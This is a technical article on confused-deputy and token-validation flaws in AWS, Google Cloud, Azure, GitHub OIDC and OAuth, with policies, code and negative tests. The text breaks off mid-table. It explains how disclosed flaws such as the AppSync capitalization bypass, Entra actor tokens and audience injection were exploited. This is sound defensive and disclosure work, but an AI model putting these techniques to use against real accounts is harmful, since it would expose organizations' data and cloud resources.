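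A company with hundreds of buckets may forget the condition on some of them. It can cover them all with a resource control policy, which sets limits on resources across an organization's accounts. AWS gives an example for S3, which has the same effect with its lines in this order:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Condition": {
      "Bool": {"aws:PrincipalIsAWSService": "true"},
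      "Null": {"aws:SourceAccount": "false"},
      "StringNotEqualsIfExists": {"aws:SourceOrgID": "o-ExampleOrg"}
    },
    "Action": "s3:*",
    "Resource": "*",
    "Principal": "*",
    "Effect": "Deny"
  }]
}
```

The policy denies a request only if all three conditions hold. "Bool" limits it to requests from AWS services, so the company's own users can work as before. "Null" tests whether a key is missing, so the value "false" means the key must be present. The policy therefore ignores any service that doesn't report which account it is acting for. "StringNotEqualsIfExists" holds if the request comes from a different organization or contains no organization ID.

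The "Null" test uses aws:SourceAccount because an attacker's account may not belong to any organization. A request on behalf of such an account contains an account number but no organization ID. If the test used aws:SourceOrgID instead, the policy would not apply to that request and so would not block it.

| Request to a company bucket | Source account | Source organization | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
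| From one of the company's users | Missing | Missing | Not denied |
| From a service that reports no source | Missing | Missing | Not denied |
| From CloudTrail, for a company account | Present | o-ExampleOrg | Not denied |
| From CloudTrail, for another company's account | Present | A different ID | **Denied** |
| From CloudTrail, for an account in no organization | Present | Missing | **Denied** |

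A request that this policy doesn't deny still needs permission from the bucket's own policy. The second row shows a remaining gap, because a service that reports no source could act for an outsider if the bucket's policy allows the request.

### The AppSync flaw

Source conditions let a resource's owner check whom a service is acting for. A service can also make that check itself. AWS AppSync did so, but researchers found a way around its check in 2022. Developers use AppSync to build an interface through which applications read and change data. A developer gives AppSync the ARN of a role, and AppSync assumes the role to reach the data. The usual trust policy let AppSync's service principal assume the role without any condition, so it didn't restrict which AppSync customer could use the role.

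AppSync compensated for this by comparing account numbers. If a customer supplied the ARN of a role in another account, AppSync rejected the request with the message "Cross-Account pass role is not allowed."

Datadog Security Labs' *A confused deputy vulnerability in AWS AppSync* (2022) explains how the check failed. The ARN went in a field called "serviceRoleArn", but AppSync accepted field names in any capitalization. When the researchers wrote "servicerolearn", AppSync skipped the comparison and still used the role. The check evidently recognized only the standard spelling, while the code that acted on the request recognized both. A service can avoid this kind of error by converting field names to a single form before any check, then acting on the same value it checked.

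If an attacker knew the ARN of a role that AppSync could assume, they could do anything the role permitted. In the researchers' demonstration, the role gave access to the entire database of a fictional event-planning company. The researchers reported the flaw on 1 September 2022. AWS reproduced the attack the next day and released a fix on 6 September, and both companies disclosed the flaw publicly on 21 November.

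AWS (2022) examined logs going back to AppSync's launch and found that the only related activity was between accounts the researcher owned. Customers would have had trouble finding an attack in their own logs, because AppSync would have been assuming a role it normally assumed. Datadog suggested looking for unusual actions, or for a burst of refused requests from an attacker trying to find out what the role permitted.

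If the service reports its source, a source condition in the role's trust policy gives the owner a check that doesn't depend on the service's own code. For example, AWS's *Azure federation role* describes a trust policy that lets AWS Systems Manager assume a role only for one account and a specified type of connector.

### Google Cloud

According to Praetorian, in 2020 vendors always accessed Google Cloud and Azure accounts with a key or other credential that the customer supplied. This prevents the attack on Example Corp, because the second customer doesn't have the first customer's key. The key works like one of Hardy's capabilities. But long-lived keys can leak, and Evans cites a 2023 Datadog report in which more than half of AWS access keys were over a year old. Evans recommends workload identity, which all three providers now support. It lets a vendor exchange a short-lived token from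 one provider for temporary credentials at another. The token may identify only the vendor, so the customer must again check whom the vendor is acting for.

Many Google services act in a customer's project (Google's unit for grouping resources) through service agents, which are accounts that Google creates and manages. Google has often fixed confused deputies by checking whether the person making the request has permission to do what the service agent will do.

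Tenable's *ImageRunner* gives a clear example from Cloud Run, a Google service that runs applications from container images, which are packages of a program and the files it needs. A developer who could update a Cloud Run service, but had no permission to read the project's private images, could still tell Cloud Run to use one. The service agent would fetch it with its own permission. By adding commands to run inside the image, the developer could then copy any code or passwords stored there.

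According to Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Privilege Escalation Vulnerability in GCP Cloud Run* (2025), the company reported the flaw to Google on 19 October 2024. Google replied five days later that Cloud Run was working as intended, but by 6 November was preparing a fix. Since 28 January 2025, Cloud Run has checked that the person deploying an image has permission to read it, which is the check on the requester that was missing from the trace of calls.

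Tenable's *ConfusedFunction* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in Google's Cloud Functions. When a developer deployed a program, another service, Cloud Build, prepared it using an account with much broader permissions than the developer needed. Cloud Build also installed any software packages the developer listed. A malicious package could run code during installation, making Cloud Build a confused deputy, and send the account's token to the developer, who could then use the stolen token directly.

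In response, Google let customers choose a less powerful account and changed the default for new projects. It left existing projects as they were so that their software would keep working. Tenable says this reduced the problem but did not remove it, because the account still needs fairly broad permissions. Tenable's *ConfusedComposer* (2025) reports a similar route to the same account through Cloud Composer, another Google service. Google has since fixed that route.

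Those flaws stayed within one customer's project, but a flaw in Apigee, Google's service for managing APIs, let one customer read another's data. According to Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Apigee Cross-Tenant Data Exfiltration via Confused Deputy*, a customer could replace a table of usage statistics with a query that pointed to another customer's storage. Apigee then ran the query with its own account, which could read many customers' storage, and returned the contents as statistics. Tenable reported the flaw on 4 June 2026, and Google said on 23 July that it had fixed the problem by adding checks on such queries.

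Sometimes the service cannot check the requester's permissions because the requester has no identity it can look up. Varonis' *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature* examines Config Connector, which lets developers create Google Cloud resources by submitting files to Kubernetes, a system for running applications on groups of machines. Kubernetes checks whether the developer may submit the file, and Google Cloud checks whether Config Connector may make the change. Neither checks whether the developer may make that change in Google Cloud. If administrators have given Config Connector control of the whole organization, a developer with no Google Cloud account could use it to make any account they choose an owner.

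Google says Config Connector works as designed and that the administrator chose both sets of permissions. The design is meant to spare developers from needing Google credentials, so Google recommends limiting what Config Connector may do. Varonis notes that the equivalent tools for AWS and Azure make such limits easier to set. AWS has a separate controller for each service, and Azure's tool can use a different identity for each group of Kubernetes users.

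### Azure

Microsoft Defender for Cloud, a security service in Azure, can also scan a customer's AWS account, which puts Microsoft in Example Corp's position. Microsoft says the customer's AWS role accepts only tokens whose audience is the Defender application. This audience check keeps out other applications, but it doesn't distinguish one Defender customer from another.

Microsoft's connectors therefore put an identifier for the customer's workspace in the session name, which AWS records when Microsoft assumes the role. The trust policy can require that name, just as it can require an external ID. This may be less dependable in practice, as Divya Mohan P (2025) complained in *AWS assumed role*, on Microsoft's support forum, that the names were not working consistently.

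Evans and his colleague Eric Johnson reported a confused deputy in Defender on 7 February 2024, and Microsoft rated it critical a month later. *Unauthorized Access to AWS Account Findings in Microsoft Defender for Cloud* (BrandonE, 2024) attributes the flaw to a faulty AWS role template in Microsoft's public code repository. In the rare cases where a customer had used the template, outsiders could, under limited circumstances, see Defender's findings about that customer's AWS account. The exposure ended by 7 March.

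In a disputed case, O'Leary (2026) reports in *Microsoft Silently Patched a CVSS 9.9 Privilege Escalation in Azure Backup* that a user who could manage Azure backups, but had no permissions in Kubernetes, could turn on backup for a Kubernetes cluster. Azure then gave its backup software full control of the cluster, which the user could exploit to extract secrets. CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates reports of security flaws, confirmed the finding in April 2026. In May, O'Leary found that the attack no longer worked and that Azure was making new permission checks.

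Microsoft told Sharma (2026, *Microsoft rejects critical Azure vulnerability report, no CVE issued*) that the behaviour was expected and that it had not changed the product. O'Leary's new error messages are good evidence that something changed between the two tests, but they don't establish what Microsoft did or why.

### Negative tests

For the vendor, the tester needs two customer accounts with Example Corp and a role in an AWS account that belongs to the first. The tester first confirms that Example Corp can read the account for the first customer, and then makes three requests that must fail:

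- The second customer enters the first customer's ARN.
- The second customer does so again, and the tester adds 12345 as the external ID in the request to Example Corp's server.
- Example Corp tries to assume the role without an external ID.

The last request is not enough alone, because a trust policy that accepts any external ID would refuse a request without one but still let the second customer in. The tester should also remove the first customer's registration and repeat the first two requests, in case they failed only because Example Corp won't register the same AWS account twice.

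For CloudTrail, the tester creates an empty bucket whose policy lets CloudTrail write to any folder, with a source condition that limits this to the tester's main account. Logs from that account must arrive. The tester then sets up CloudTrail in a second account, outside the organization, to send its logs to the same bucket, and those logs must not arrive. The policy allows every folder because a folder restriction could block the second account's logs even if the source condition were missing.

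To test a service that does its own check of the requester, the tester submits the ARN of a role in another account they own, first with the standard field name and then with different capitalization in the field name. The service must refuse both requests. To test Google Cloud, a developer who has permission to update a Cloud Run service but not to read a particular private image tries to deploy that image. Cloud Run must refuse the deployment.

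## Checking the issuer, tenant and subject of a token

An external ID or a source condition identifies the customer a deputy is acting for. When a caller presents a token instead, that information is in the token's claims, and the recipient has to compare it with the request. A recipient that checks only the signature and the audience can let in unauthorized callers who hold genuine tokens.

### What a signature proves

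An issuer signs each token with a private key and publishes the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the issuer wrote the token's claims and that nobody has changed them since. But a large issuer signs tokens for everyone who uses it. GitHub signs tokens for any customer's automated jobs, and Entra ID, Microsoft's sign-in service for organizations, signs tokens for many tenants with the same keys. A stranger with an account at either company can therefore get a token with a valid signature.

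The recipient also has to check the token's expiry time, its audience and four other things:

| Check | Where the information is | What the check prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The "iss" claim | Accepting a token from an identity system the service doesn't trust |
| Tenant | A tenant claim, the issuer or part of the subject | Giving one customer another customer's data |
| Subject | The "sub" claim or another permanent ID | Letting in everyone else in the right tenant |
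| Token type | The "typ" field in the token's header | Accepting a token meant for another purpose, such as proof of sign-in |

Microsoft describes how a service that accepts many Entra tenants should check the issuer. Each public key that Microsoft publishes comes with the issuer it belongs to. For a shared key, this is a template with a gap for the tenant's ID, which the service fills in from the token's "tid" claim. Other keys belong to a single tenant, such as the one for personal accounts, and the service must refuse any other tenant's token signed with them. In simplified form, the checks are:

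```python
key = trusted_keys[header["kid"]]
verify_signature(token, key)
expected_issuer = key.issuer.replace("{tenantid}", claims["tid"])
require(claims["iss"] == expected_issuer)
require(claims["tid"] == record.tenant_id)
```

The comparison with "expected_issuer" shows only that the token's issuer and tenant ID agree, so a stranger's token from their own tenant passes. The last line rejects that token by comparing its tenant with the tenant that owns the requested record. The service must take "record.tenant_id" from its own database, because a caller could put any tenant's ID in the request.

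Two tenants can each have a user whose "sub" is ABC123, so "sub" alone does not identify a user. Microsoft recommends identifying users by the tenant ID together with "oid", a permanent ID for a user or program. It warns against using email addresses, because they are not unique and a tenant's administrators can sometimes control them. If the invoicing service recognized users by email, an administrator at Birch could give a Birch user the address of Alder's owner. A service that checks only that the tenant is right and that some "oid" is present would admit every person and program in that tenant.

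An ID token, which tells an application who has signed in, can pass the issuer, tenant and subject checks, but Microsoft says that services shouldn't use ID tokens for authorization. Bertocci's access-token standard helps services tell access tokens from ID tokens. According to Duende Software's *Why a Standard JWT Access Token Matters* (2026), an access token that follows the standard has the type "at+jwt" in its header, whereas most earlier tokens of every kind had "JWT" or no type.

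Microsoft's sample access token still has "JWT", so a service that accepts Entra tokens may need another way to tell access tokens from ID tokens. If it serves only signed-in users, it can require the "scp" (scope) claim, which ID tokens lack. Access tokens for programs that act without a user also lack "scp", so a service that accepts those needs a separate rule.

### Cloud access without a stored secret

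A company's own programs can also use workload identity federation, the exchange of an outside token for temporary cloud credentials that Evans recommends to vendors. GitHub Actions, which runs automated jobs called workflows, has offered this since 2021. Before then, developers usually stored a long-lived cloud key with their code's settings. If Alder keeps its website's code on GitHub and publishes the site on AWS, the exchange works like this:

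1. Alder's workflow asks GitHub for a token.
2. GitHub signs a token that identifies the repository (the project's store of code) and usually the branch, which is a line of changes within it.
3. The workflow sends AWS the token and the ARN of the role it wants.
4. AWS verifies the signature and compares the token's claims with the role's trust policy.
5. AWS returns temporary credentials for the role.

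Alder's role might have this trust policy:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Condition": {
      "StringEquals": {
        "token.actions.githubusercontent.com:aud": "sts.amazonaws.com"
      }
    },
    "Principal": {
      "Federated": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:oidc-provider/token.actions.githubusercontent.com"
    },
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": "sts:AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity"
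  }]
}
```

The policy checks the issuer, under "Principal", and the audience. Anyone on GitHub who knows the role's ARN can satisfy both checks, because all GitHub Actions customers normally share one issuer and, according to GitHub, a workflow can choose its own audience. So a stranger can create a repository, run a workflow that requests a token for "sts.amazonaws.com", and assume Alder's role.

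Alder should replace the condition with one that also checks the subject:

```json
"Condition": {
  "StringEquals": {
    "token.actions.githubusercontent.com:sub": "repo:alder@4821/website@90317:ref:refs/heads/main",
    "token.actions.githubusercontent.com:aud": "sts.amazonaws.com"
  }
}
```

Now only workflows on the main branch of Alder's website repository can assume the role. The numbers are permanent IDs for the owner and repository, which GitHub began adding to subjects in 2026.

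Some developers use "StringLike" with an asterisk to admit more than one subject, but a misplaced asterisk can also admit outsiders. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenID Connect* warns that a pattern with an asterisk directly after the organization's name also matches longer names that begin with it, which anyone can register.

| Pattern for the subject | Who can assume the role |
|---|---|
| repo:alder\* | Any repository whose owner's name begins with "alder", including a stranger's "alder-fake" |
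| repo:alder@4821/\* | Any repository that belongs to Alder |
| repo:alder@4821/website@90317:\* | Any branch or pull request (a proposed change) in the website repository |

### How roles came to be exposed

Datadog Security Labs' *No keys attached* (2023) searched public workflows and found over 500 role ARNs from more than 275 AWS accounts. The researchers tried to assume each role from their own GitHub repository and succeeded with "a number" of them. They did not publish a count, so the share of tested roles that were exposed is unknown. Rijal, Nipper and Emek independently described similar errors in *Identifying vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions & AWS OIDC Configurations*. Rezonate's *From GitHub to Account Takeover* found dozens of organizations exposed on AWS and Google Cloud.

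The roles that Datadog assumed included one belonging to the UK's Government Digital Service. The agency's developers had written conditions for the subject and the audience. They used Terraform, a tool that creates cloud resources from configuration files, and put each condition in its own block named "StringEquals". Terraform keeps only the last block with a given name, so it silently discarded the subject condition. The role could read and change every repository in its AWS account's code store, including copies of private ones.

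Datadog reported the error on 9 May 2023, and the agency corrected it in under 26 hours. The agency said it found no exploitation in its logs. Wiz's *A security community success story of mitigating a misconfiguration* found the same duplicate in a popular online tutorial. Because the source code looked correct in these cases, engineers should also inspect the policy AWS has stored.

According to Wiz, AWS emailed affected customers on 18 August 2023 and, from 6 September, blocked most new GitHub policies that lacked a subject condition. From 1 November, the rule was also to apply to customers who already had such policies. Datadog says AWS began blocking new vulnerable roles in June 2025, but it may be referring to AWS's later, wider rule for shared issuers.

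AWS's *Identity-provider controls for shared OIDC providers* sets out that wider rule. A private issuer's address belongs to one organization, so checking the issuer also identifies the tenant. With a shared issuer, the tenant appears in some other claim, and AWS now rejects new or edited trust policies that don't test it. The claim varies by provider:

| Shared issuer | What separates its customers |
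|---|---|
| GitHub Actions, GitLab, Terraform Cloud | Subject |
| Amazon Cognito, Pulumi Cloud, Vercel's shared issuer | Audience |
| Azure Sentinel | Name of the AWS session |

A claim can also look unique to one customer when it isn't. Wiz's *Avoiding mistakes with AWS OIDC integration conditions* reviewed more than twenty vendors and found that one, env0, gives all its customers the same random-looking audience value.

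AWS does not apply its rule to an existing policy until somebody edits it, so an old role can remain open. For GitHub, according to AWS's *Create a role for OpenID Connect federation (console)*, the rule requires only a subject condition whose value is more than a bare wildcard. By that description, "repo:\*" would pass, even though it matches every repository on GitHub. For Terraform Cloud, AWS also refuses requests to assume a role that lacks the subject condition, which protects old roles too.

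GitHub (2022) announced that organizations using GitHub Enterprise can have their own issuer address. If a role trusts only that address, outsiders can't assume the role even when the subject condition is missing.

AWS's own tools also created exposed roles. Amazon Cognito is a sign-in service in which each application has an identity pool, and the audience of a Cognito token is the pool's ID. AWS Amplify, a tool for building applications, creates roles for their users. Datadog Security Labs' *Amplified exposure* (2024) found two ways in which Amplify had left out the audience check:

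- Roles made with versions from July 2018 to August 2019 checked at most whether a user had signed in, without checking which pool the user belonged to.
- With versions from August 2019 to January 2024, removing an application's sign-in component also removed the whole condition and left its roles open.

In either case, a stranger could create an identity pool, get a token from it and assume the role. The researchers collected over 8,000 role ARNs from public code and tested them in about five minutes. They again did not publish how many were vulnerable, but over 90% of the vulnerable roles had similar names, which led them to Amplify. Three vulnerable roles belonged to AWS itself.

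Datadog reported the flaw, CVE-2024-28056, on 9 January 2024, and AWS corrected Amplify's command-line tool that day. AWS then changed the service that issues temporary credentials so that nobody could assume these roles from another AWS account. It made this change on 28 February for roles with no condition and on 8 April for the others. Unlike the GitHub rule, the change protected roles that nobody had edited. Someone could still assume them through an identity pool in the same account.

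### When a repository name changes hands

A correct subject check can fail years later if the subject contains a name that somebody else can take over. Until 2026, GitHub's subjects identified a repository only by its name and its owner's name. If Alder closed its GitHub account and left the AWS role in place, a stranger could register "alder", create a repository called "website" and get tokens with the old subject.

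Skverer (2026), in *Sub:jugation*, measured how often companies leave such roles behind. His employer, Astrix Security, can see the configuration of thousands of cloud environments. In those environments, 14% of the GitHub owner names trusted by AWS roles were unregistered, as were 24% of those trusted by Azure identities, so anyone could register them. These are shares of names, not of roles, and the environments are not a random sample. Astrix sells a product that finds such roles.

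An attacker must also identify the role. Skverer found about 10,000 public workflows that obtained cloud access this way, and over 13% of them showed the role or its equivalent in plain text. About 60 owner names a month were disappearing, so he estimated that attackers could take over more than eight cloud identities a month using only public information. This estimate assumes that owners whose names disappear expose their roles as often as other owners.

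Skverer reported the problem to GitHub in February 2025. GitHub (2026) responded by adding the permanent IDs shown in Alder's corrected policy. Repositories created, renamed or transferred after 15 July 2026 use the new format automatically. Other repositories keep the old format unless their owners opt in. The change does not cover GitHub's self-hosted product.

A stranger who now recreates an old repository gets a subject with new IDs, which doesn't match a policy that requires the exact old name. But a repository recreated before the deadline can still produce the old subject.

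According to BoostSecurity Labs' *Sleeper Squats*, GitHub's first version of the new format had its own flaw because it joined names and IDs with hyphens, as in "repo:alder-4821/website-90317". GitHub allows hyphens in names, so a stranger could register an organization called "alder-4821", create a repository called "website-90317" and get the same subject in the old format. GitHub withdrew the feature about an hour after BoostSecurity reported the flaw on 24 April 2026, and later replaced the hyphens with @ signs, which its names can't contain.

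Checking the numeric ID as a separate claim avoids this ambiguity. PyPI, the main public index of Python software, already compares the owner's ID this way. AWS (2026) announced in February that trust policies can test additional GitHub claims, which its documentation lists.

The owner of an existing repository has to update the cloud policy when switching formats, or the repository's workflows will lose access. For Azure, the migration notice *Microsoft Entra* recommends adding a second credential for the new subject, testing it and then deleting the old one. Azure would still trust the old name if the old credential were left in place.

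### The Entra ID actor-token flaw

In the GitHub and Cognito cases, customers could fix the trust policy themselves. Entra ID customers could not do the same in 2025 because the flaw was in one of Microsoft's own services, which failed to check a token's tenant. In *One Token to rule them all*, Mollema (2025) describes how this flaw would have let him act as any user in any Entra tenant, except probably tenants in separate national clouds.

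Microsoft's services used internal credentials called actor tokens to call one another on behalf of users. For example, when a user created certain groups through Exchange, Microsoft's email service, Exchange might use an actor token to create the group in Entra ID. The calling service placed the signed actor token inside a second token that identified the user. The second token was unsigned, so the only basis for trusting it was the actor token inside.

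Both tokens named a tenant, but the Azure AD Graph API, an older interface for managing Entra ID, did not require the two tenants to match. It accepted the actor token as genuine, then acted in the tenant named by the unsigned token. An actor token from Mollema's test tenant therefore worked in other tenants he had access to. The API should have compared the tenant in the signed token with the tenant whose data the caller requested, as the last line of the code above does.

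An attacker could have read users' personal details, security settings and recovery keys for encrypted computers. The attacker could also have impersonated a Global Administrator, who controls an entire tenant, to create accounts and access the organization's email, files and Azure resources.

Organizations use Entra's Conditional Access rules to restrict sign-ins, for example to approved devices. Actor tokens bypassed these rules, so no setting could have protected a tenant. No one could revoke an actor token during the 24 hours it lasted.

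Logs were little help either. Microsoft did not log when actor tokens were issued, and any such log would have been in the attacker's tenant. Services created the unsigned tokens without contacting Entra ID, and the Azure AD Graph API did not log reads. Changes were usually logged, but under the name of the impersonated administrator. One clue was that the entry combined the administrator's username with the display name of a Microsoft service such as Exchange.

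Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July 2025, and Microsoft released a fix worldwide on 17 July. On 6 August it also stopped customers' tenants from obtaining actor tokens for this API. Microsoft's *Azure Entra ID Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2025), published on 4 September, lists the flaw as CVE-2025-55241 and rates it critical, with the maximum severity score of 10.0. SecurityWeek's *All Microsoft Entra Tenants Were Exposed to Silent Compromise* quotes Microsoft as saying that customers did not need to do anything.

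According to Mollema, Microsoft's internal telemetry showed no abuse of the flaw. Customers can't confirm this from their own logs, which would not show an attacker who only read data. They can use a query Mollema published to search for changes with the mismatched names.

### Negative tests

Testing the tenant check requires two Entra tenants, Alder and Birch, that use the same service. A Birch user gets an access token for the service and opens a Birch record, which confirms that the token is valid. The service must refuse when the user requests an Alder record with the same token, even if the request includes Alder's tenant ID. It must also refuse an ID token from an Alder user.

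For GitHub, the tester first confirms that a workflow on the main branch of Alder's website repository can assume the AWS role. The tester then copies the workflow to another organization's repository and requests the same role with the same audience. AWS must reject the request, even though GitHub signed the token correctly. It must also reject requests when the other organization's name begins with "alder" and when the workflow runs from a different branch of Alder's repository.

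## Binding a token to one recipient

A token can pass every check on its issuer, tenant and subject and still be meant for a different service. Suppose a user keeps a calendar with one service and contacts with another, and both services trust the same authorization server. If the contacts service accepts a calendar token's scope but doesn't check its audience, the calendar service can use the tokens it receives to read users' contacts.

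Audience restriction binds a token to one recipient. The client tells the authorization server which service the token is for, the authorization server writes that service into the token's "aud" claim, and the recipient rejects the token if the claim doesn't match its own identifier.

### From request to refusal

The first step has its own Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standard, *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0* (RFC 8707), by Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig. It defines a request parameter called "resource", which holds the address of the API the client wants to use. Before this standard, some clients put the address in the scope, and some companies invented their own parameters.

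The calendar and contacts services come from their standard. Real requests use complete addresses beginning with "https://", which the examples here leave out. The exchange runs as follows:

1. The client sends the user to the authorization server, asks for the scopes "calendar" and "contacts", and names both services as resources.
2. The user approves, and the client receives a code.
3. The client exchanges the code for an access token, this time naming only cal.example.com. It also receives a refresh token, a credential for getting more access tokens later.
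4. The client sends the refresh token to the authorization server, names contacts.example.com and receives a second access token.

Decoded, the first access token contains these claims:

```json
{
  "aud": "cal.example.com",
  "scope": "calendar",
  "sub": "__b_c",
  "iss": "authorization-server.example.com",
  "exp": 1588420800
}
```

The second has the same issuer and subject, but its audience is contacts.example.com, its scope is "contacts" and it expires 26 seconds later.

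The refresh token still covers everything the user approved, so it is attractive to thieves. In *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security*, Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues therefore add a rule for applications that cannot keep a secret, such as those running in a browser. The authorization server must either tie the refresh token to a key that the application holds or replace the token every time the application uses it. If someone later presents a replaced token, two parties have a copy, so the server revokes the current token.

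When the calendar service receives an access token, it checks the audience. The claim may hold one value or a list, so the code has to handle both:

```python
audiences = claims["aud"]
if isinstance(audiences, str):
    audiences = [audiences]
require("cal.example.com" in audiences)
```

Without the two middle lines, Python would look for the identifier anywhere in the audience string, so "cal.example.com.attacker.net" would pass. Lodderstedt and colleagues require every resource server to check the audience on every request and refuse any token meant for another server.

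The authorization server may copy the client's resource value into the audience or translate it into a more general identifier, so the calendar service's engineers have to find out which value to expect. Campbell and colleagues recommend that the client use the API's base address as the resource value. For example, an API for managing accounts might have separate addresses for users and groups under apps.example.com/scim/, and a token for that base address would work at both. If several applications share a host, the client should include the part of the path that identifies the right one.

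Using a real network address also protects against a counterfeit service. An attacker might set up a false calendar service and trick a client into using it. If the client requests a token for the address where it actually sends requests, the token's audience will be the counterfeit's address, and the real calendar service will refuse the token. With an abstract name such as "calendar", the client would need another way to check which addresses the name covers. An authorization server that has a list of all its resource servers can stop the attack earlier by refusing to issue tokens for unknown addresses. RFC 8707 defines the error code "invalid_target" for this.

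### One token for several recipients

A client can also ask for a single token that works at both services. Campbell and colleagues interpret this as a request for every scope at every resource, so two scopes and two resources produce four combinations. In their example the extra combinations may do no harm, since the scope "contacts" probably means nothing to a calendar service. But some services use the same scope names. Suppose a client wants to read the calendar and delete old contacts, and asks for "read" and "delete" at both services:

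| Scope | At the calendar service | At the contacts service |
|---|---|---|
| read | Intended | Not intended |
| delete | **Not intended** | Intended |

If a single token carries both the read and delete scopes for a calendar and a contact list, a client meant only to read the calendar and delete contacts can also delete calendar entries. Two separate tokens, one for reading the calendar and one for deleting contacts, would grant only the intended access. Campbell and colleagues also want the authorization server to leave out any scope that a resource can't process. This protects privacy too, because a list of scopes can reveal which other services somebody uses.

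Another weakness of a bearer token with two audiences is that each recipient can use it at the other. Once the client has presented the token to the calendar service, that service can present it to the contacts service, which will accept it because its own identifier is in the audience list. Campbell and colleagues therefore encourage clients to name one resource per token, and warn that using several audiences requires a high degree of trust among the recipients.

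On a service with many tenants, the resource parameter should also identify the tenant. If Alder's and Birch's invoices are at api.example.com/alder/ and api.example.com/birch/, a token for api.example.com passes the audience check for either shop's records. A token for api.example.com/birch/ passes only for Birch's records, provided that the service derives the expected audience from the shop that owns the requested record. The authorization server must also check that the user is allowed to have a token for Birch, because the client chooses the value of the resource parameter.

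### What the server may leave undone

In IETF standards, "MUST" marks an absolute requirement and "SHOULD" allows exceptions for good reasons. A recipient MUST refuse a token meant for another recipient, but RFC 8707 says only that the authorization server "SHOULD" restrict the audience to the resource the client named. If the server doesn't do so, the token may have an audience so broad that many services accept it.

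The client may not notice, because RFC 8707 does not require the server to confirm which resource it accepted. McGuinness, Hanson and Skokan (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 Resource Parameter in Access Token Response*, list what existing servers may do with the parameter:

- ignore it and issue a token with no restriction to a resource;
- ignore it and choose a resource themselves;
- accept every resource the client named;
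- accept only some of them, without telling the client which;
- substitute other resources;
- refuse the request.

Unless the server refuses, the client cannot reliably tell which of these happened. Reading the token doesn't reliably help, because OAuth treats its contents as opaque to the client. Even if the client can decode them, the audience may be an internal name with no obvious connection to the API's address.

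This matters most when a client discovers APIs while it is running, as agents do through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a protocol for calling tools that also uses the resource parameter. An API can publish a file that tells clients which authorization server to use. McGuinness and colleagues describe how an attacker could exploit this:

1. The attacker runs an API at api.example.net/data. Its file names a legitimate authorization server and lists ordinary-looking scopes, "data:read" and "data:write".
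2. A client that is already registered with that server requests a token for the attacker's API.
3. The server ignores the resource parameter. It asks the user to approve the scopes and issues a token for them.
4. The client presents the token to the attacker's API.
5. The attacker uses the token at a genuine API that trusts the same server and accepts the same scopes.

The user may approve because the server and the client are both familiar, and the approval page may not show the API's address prominently.

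### Drafts that return the resource

McGuinness and colleagues propose that the authorization server return a "resource" field along with the token. If the client named any resources, the server must include at least one of them in this field or refuse to issue a token. It may add others that its own policy assigns.

The rules for the client depend on how it found the servers. A client that discovered either the API or the authorization server at run time must discard the token if the field is missing or contains none of the resources it requested. In the attack above, the client would discard the token before step 4. A client whose developers configured both addresses in advance may continue to use an authorization server that doesn't return the field.

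An earlier draft, Skokan's (2026) *Resource Indicator Response Parameter for OAuth 2.0*, instead let the server omit the field when the token was for exactly the resources the client had requested. That makes responses shorter, but an older server that ignores the parameter also omits the field, so the client can't tell whether the token is restricted as requested or not restricted at all. Skokan (2026) told the working group's mailing list in March that he would prefer a full revision of RFC 8707. He later joined McGuinness and Hanson as a co-author of their draft, and his own draft expired on 3 September.

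The joint draft is still an individual proposal that the IETF's OAuth working group has not adopted. The revision of 25 October 2026 only kept the draft active. Engineers can't yet assume that an authorization server will return the field, and a client that enforces the strict rule will be unable to use servers that omit it.

Lodderstedt and colleagues had considered a similar idea, having the authorization server tell the client where a token is safe to use, and recommended against it. They cite research showing that many clients omit security checks or implement them badly, and prefer to put the checks in the servers, which are fewer. McGuinness and colleagues accept part of this objection, calling the client's check an additional defence and acknowledging that it doesn't stop a malicious API from reusing a token. A returned resource also doesn't prove that the "aud" claim is correct, because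 the draft leaves that claim's value to the authorization server. Protection is stronger when the authorization server restricts every token and every recipient checks the restriction. The new field would help a client detect an authorization server that doesn't restrict its tokens properly.

### Audience injection

Even a correct comparison does not protect the token if an attacker can choose the audience. In 2024, Pedram Hosseyni, Ralf Küsters and Tim Würtele of the University of Stuttgart found such an attack while analysing OpenID Federation, a standard for establishing trust among many organizations' sign-in systems. They published it as a preprint in 2025 and presented it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2026.

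The attack involves a different token, the client assertion, which a client uses to prove its identity to an authorization server. The client writes the assertion, signs it with a private key and names the authorization server in the "aud" claim. Many standards allowed or encouraged clients to identify the server by its token endpoint, the address where it issues tokens.

Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues (2026), in *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice*, set out the conditions. The client must:

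- use at least two authorization servers, one of them malicious;
- sign assertions for both with the same key;
- have the same client ID at both;
- use the token endpoint as the audience;
- authenticate to the malicious server at some address other than its token endpoint.

The attacker can arrange the matching ID, because client IDs are not secret and an authorization server can assign them when clients register. The attacker then publishes false information about the malicious server:

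| | Honest server | Attacker's server |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer identifier | honest.com | attacker.com |
| Token endpoint | honest.com/token | **honest.com/token** |
| ID given to the client | cid | cid |

The client next contacts the attacker's server, for example to make a pushed authorization request. In this kind of request, the client sends the details of what it wants directly to the authorization server before sending the user there. The client has to authenticate, so it looks up the server's token endpoint and signs an assertion with these claims:

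```json
{
  "aud": "honest.com/token",
  "sub": "cid",
  "iss": "cid"
}
```

The attacker receives the assertion and forwards it to the honest server, which accepts the attacker as the client because the signature is genuine, the ID belongs to a registered client and the audience is correct. The attack needs an address other than the token endpoint because a token request would go straight to honest.com, and the attacker would never see the assertion. The researchers confirmed the attack for pushed authorization requests, token revocation requests and two methods of signing in through a separate device.

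The client is a confused deputy here. It signs with its own key, but the attacker has chosen where the signature will be valid.

An attacker with the assertion can get any access tokens that the honest server issues to the client for its own use. The attacker can also start a sign-in at the honest server in the client's name. The user sees a request from a client they trust and approves it, and the attacker receives the access token.

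The flaw affected standards from two organizations, the IETF and the OpenID Foundation, which develops sign-in standards built on OAuth:

| Standard | Use | Response |
|---|---|---|
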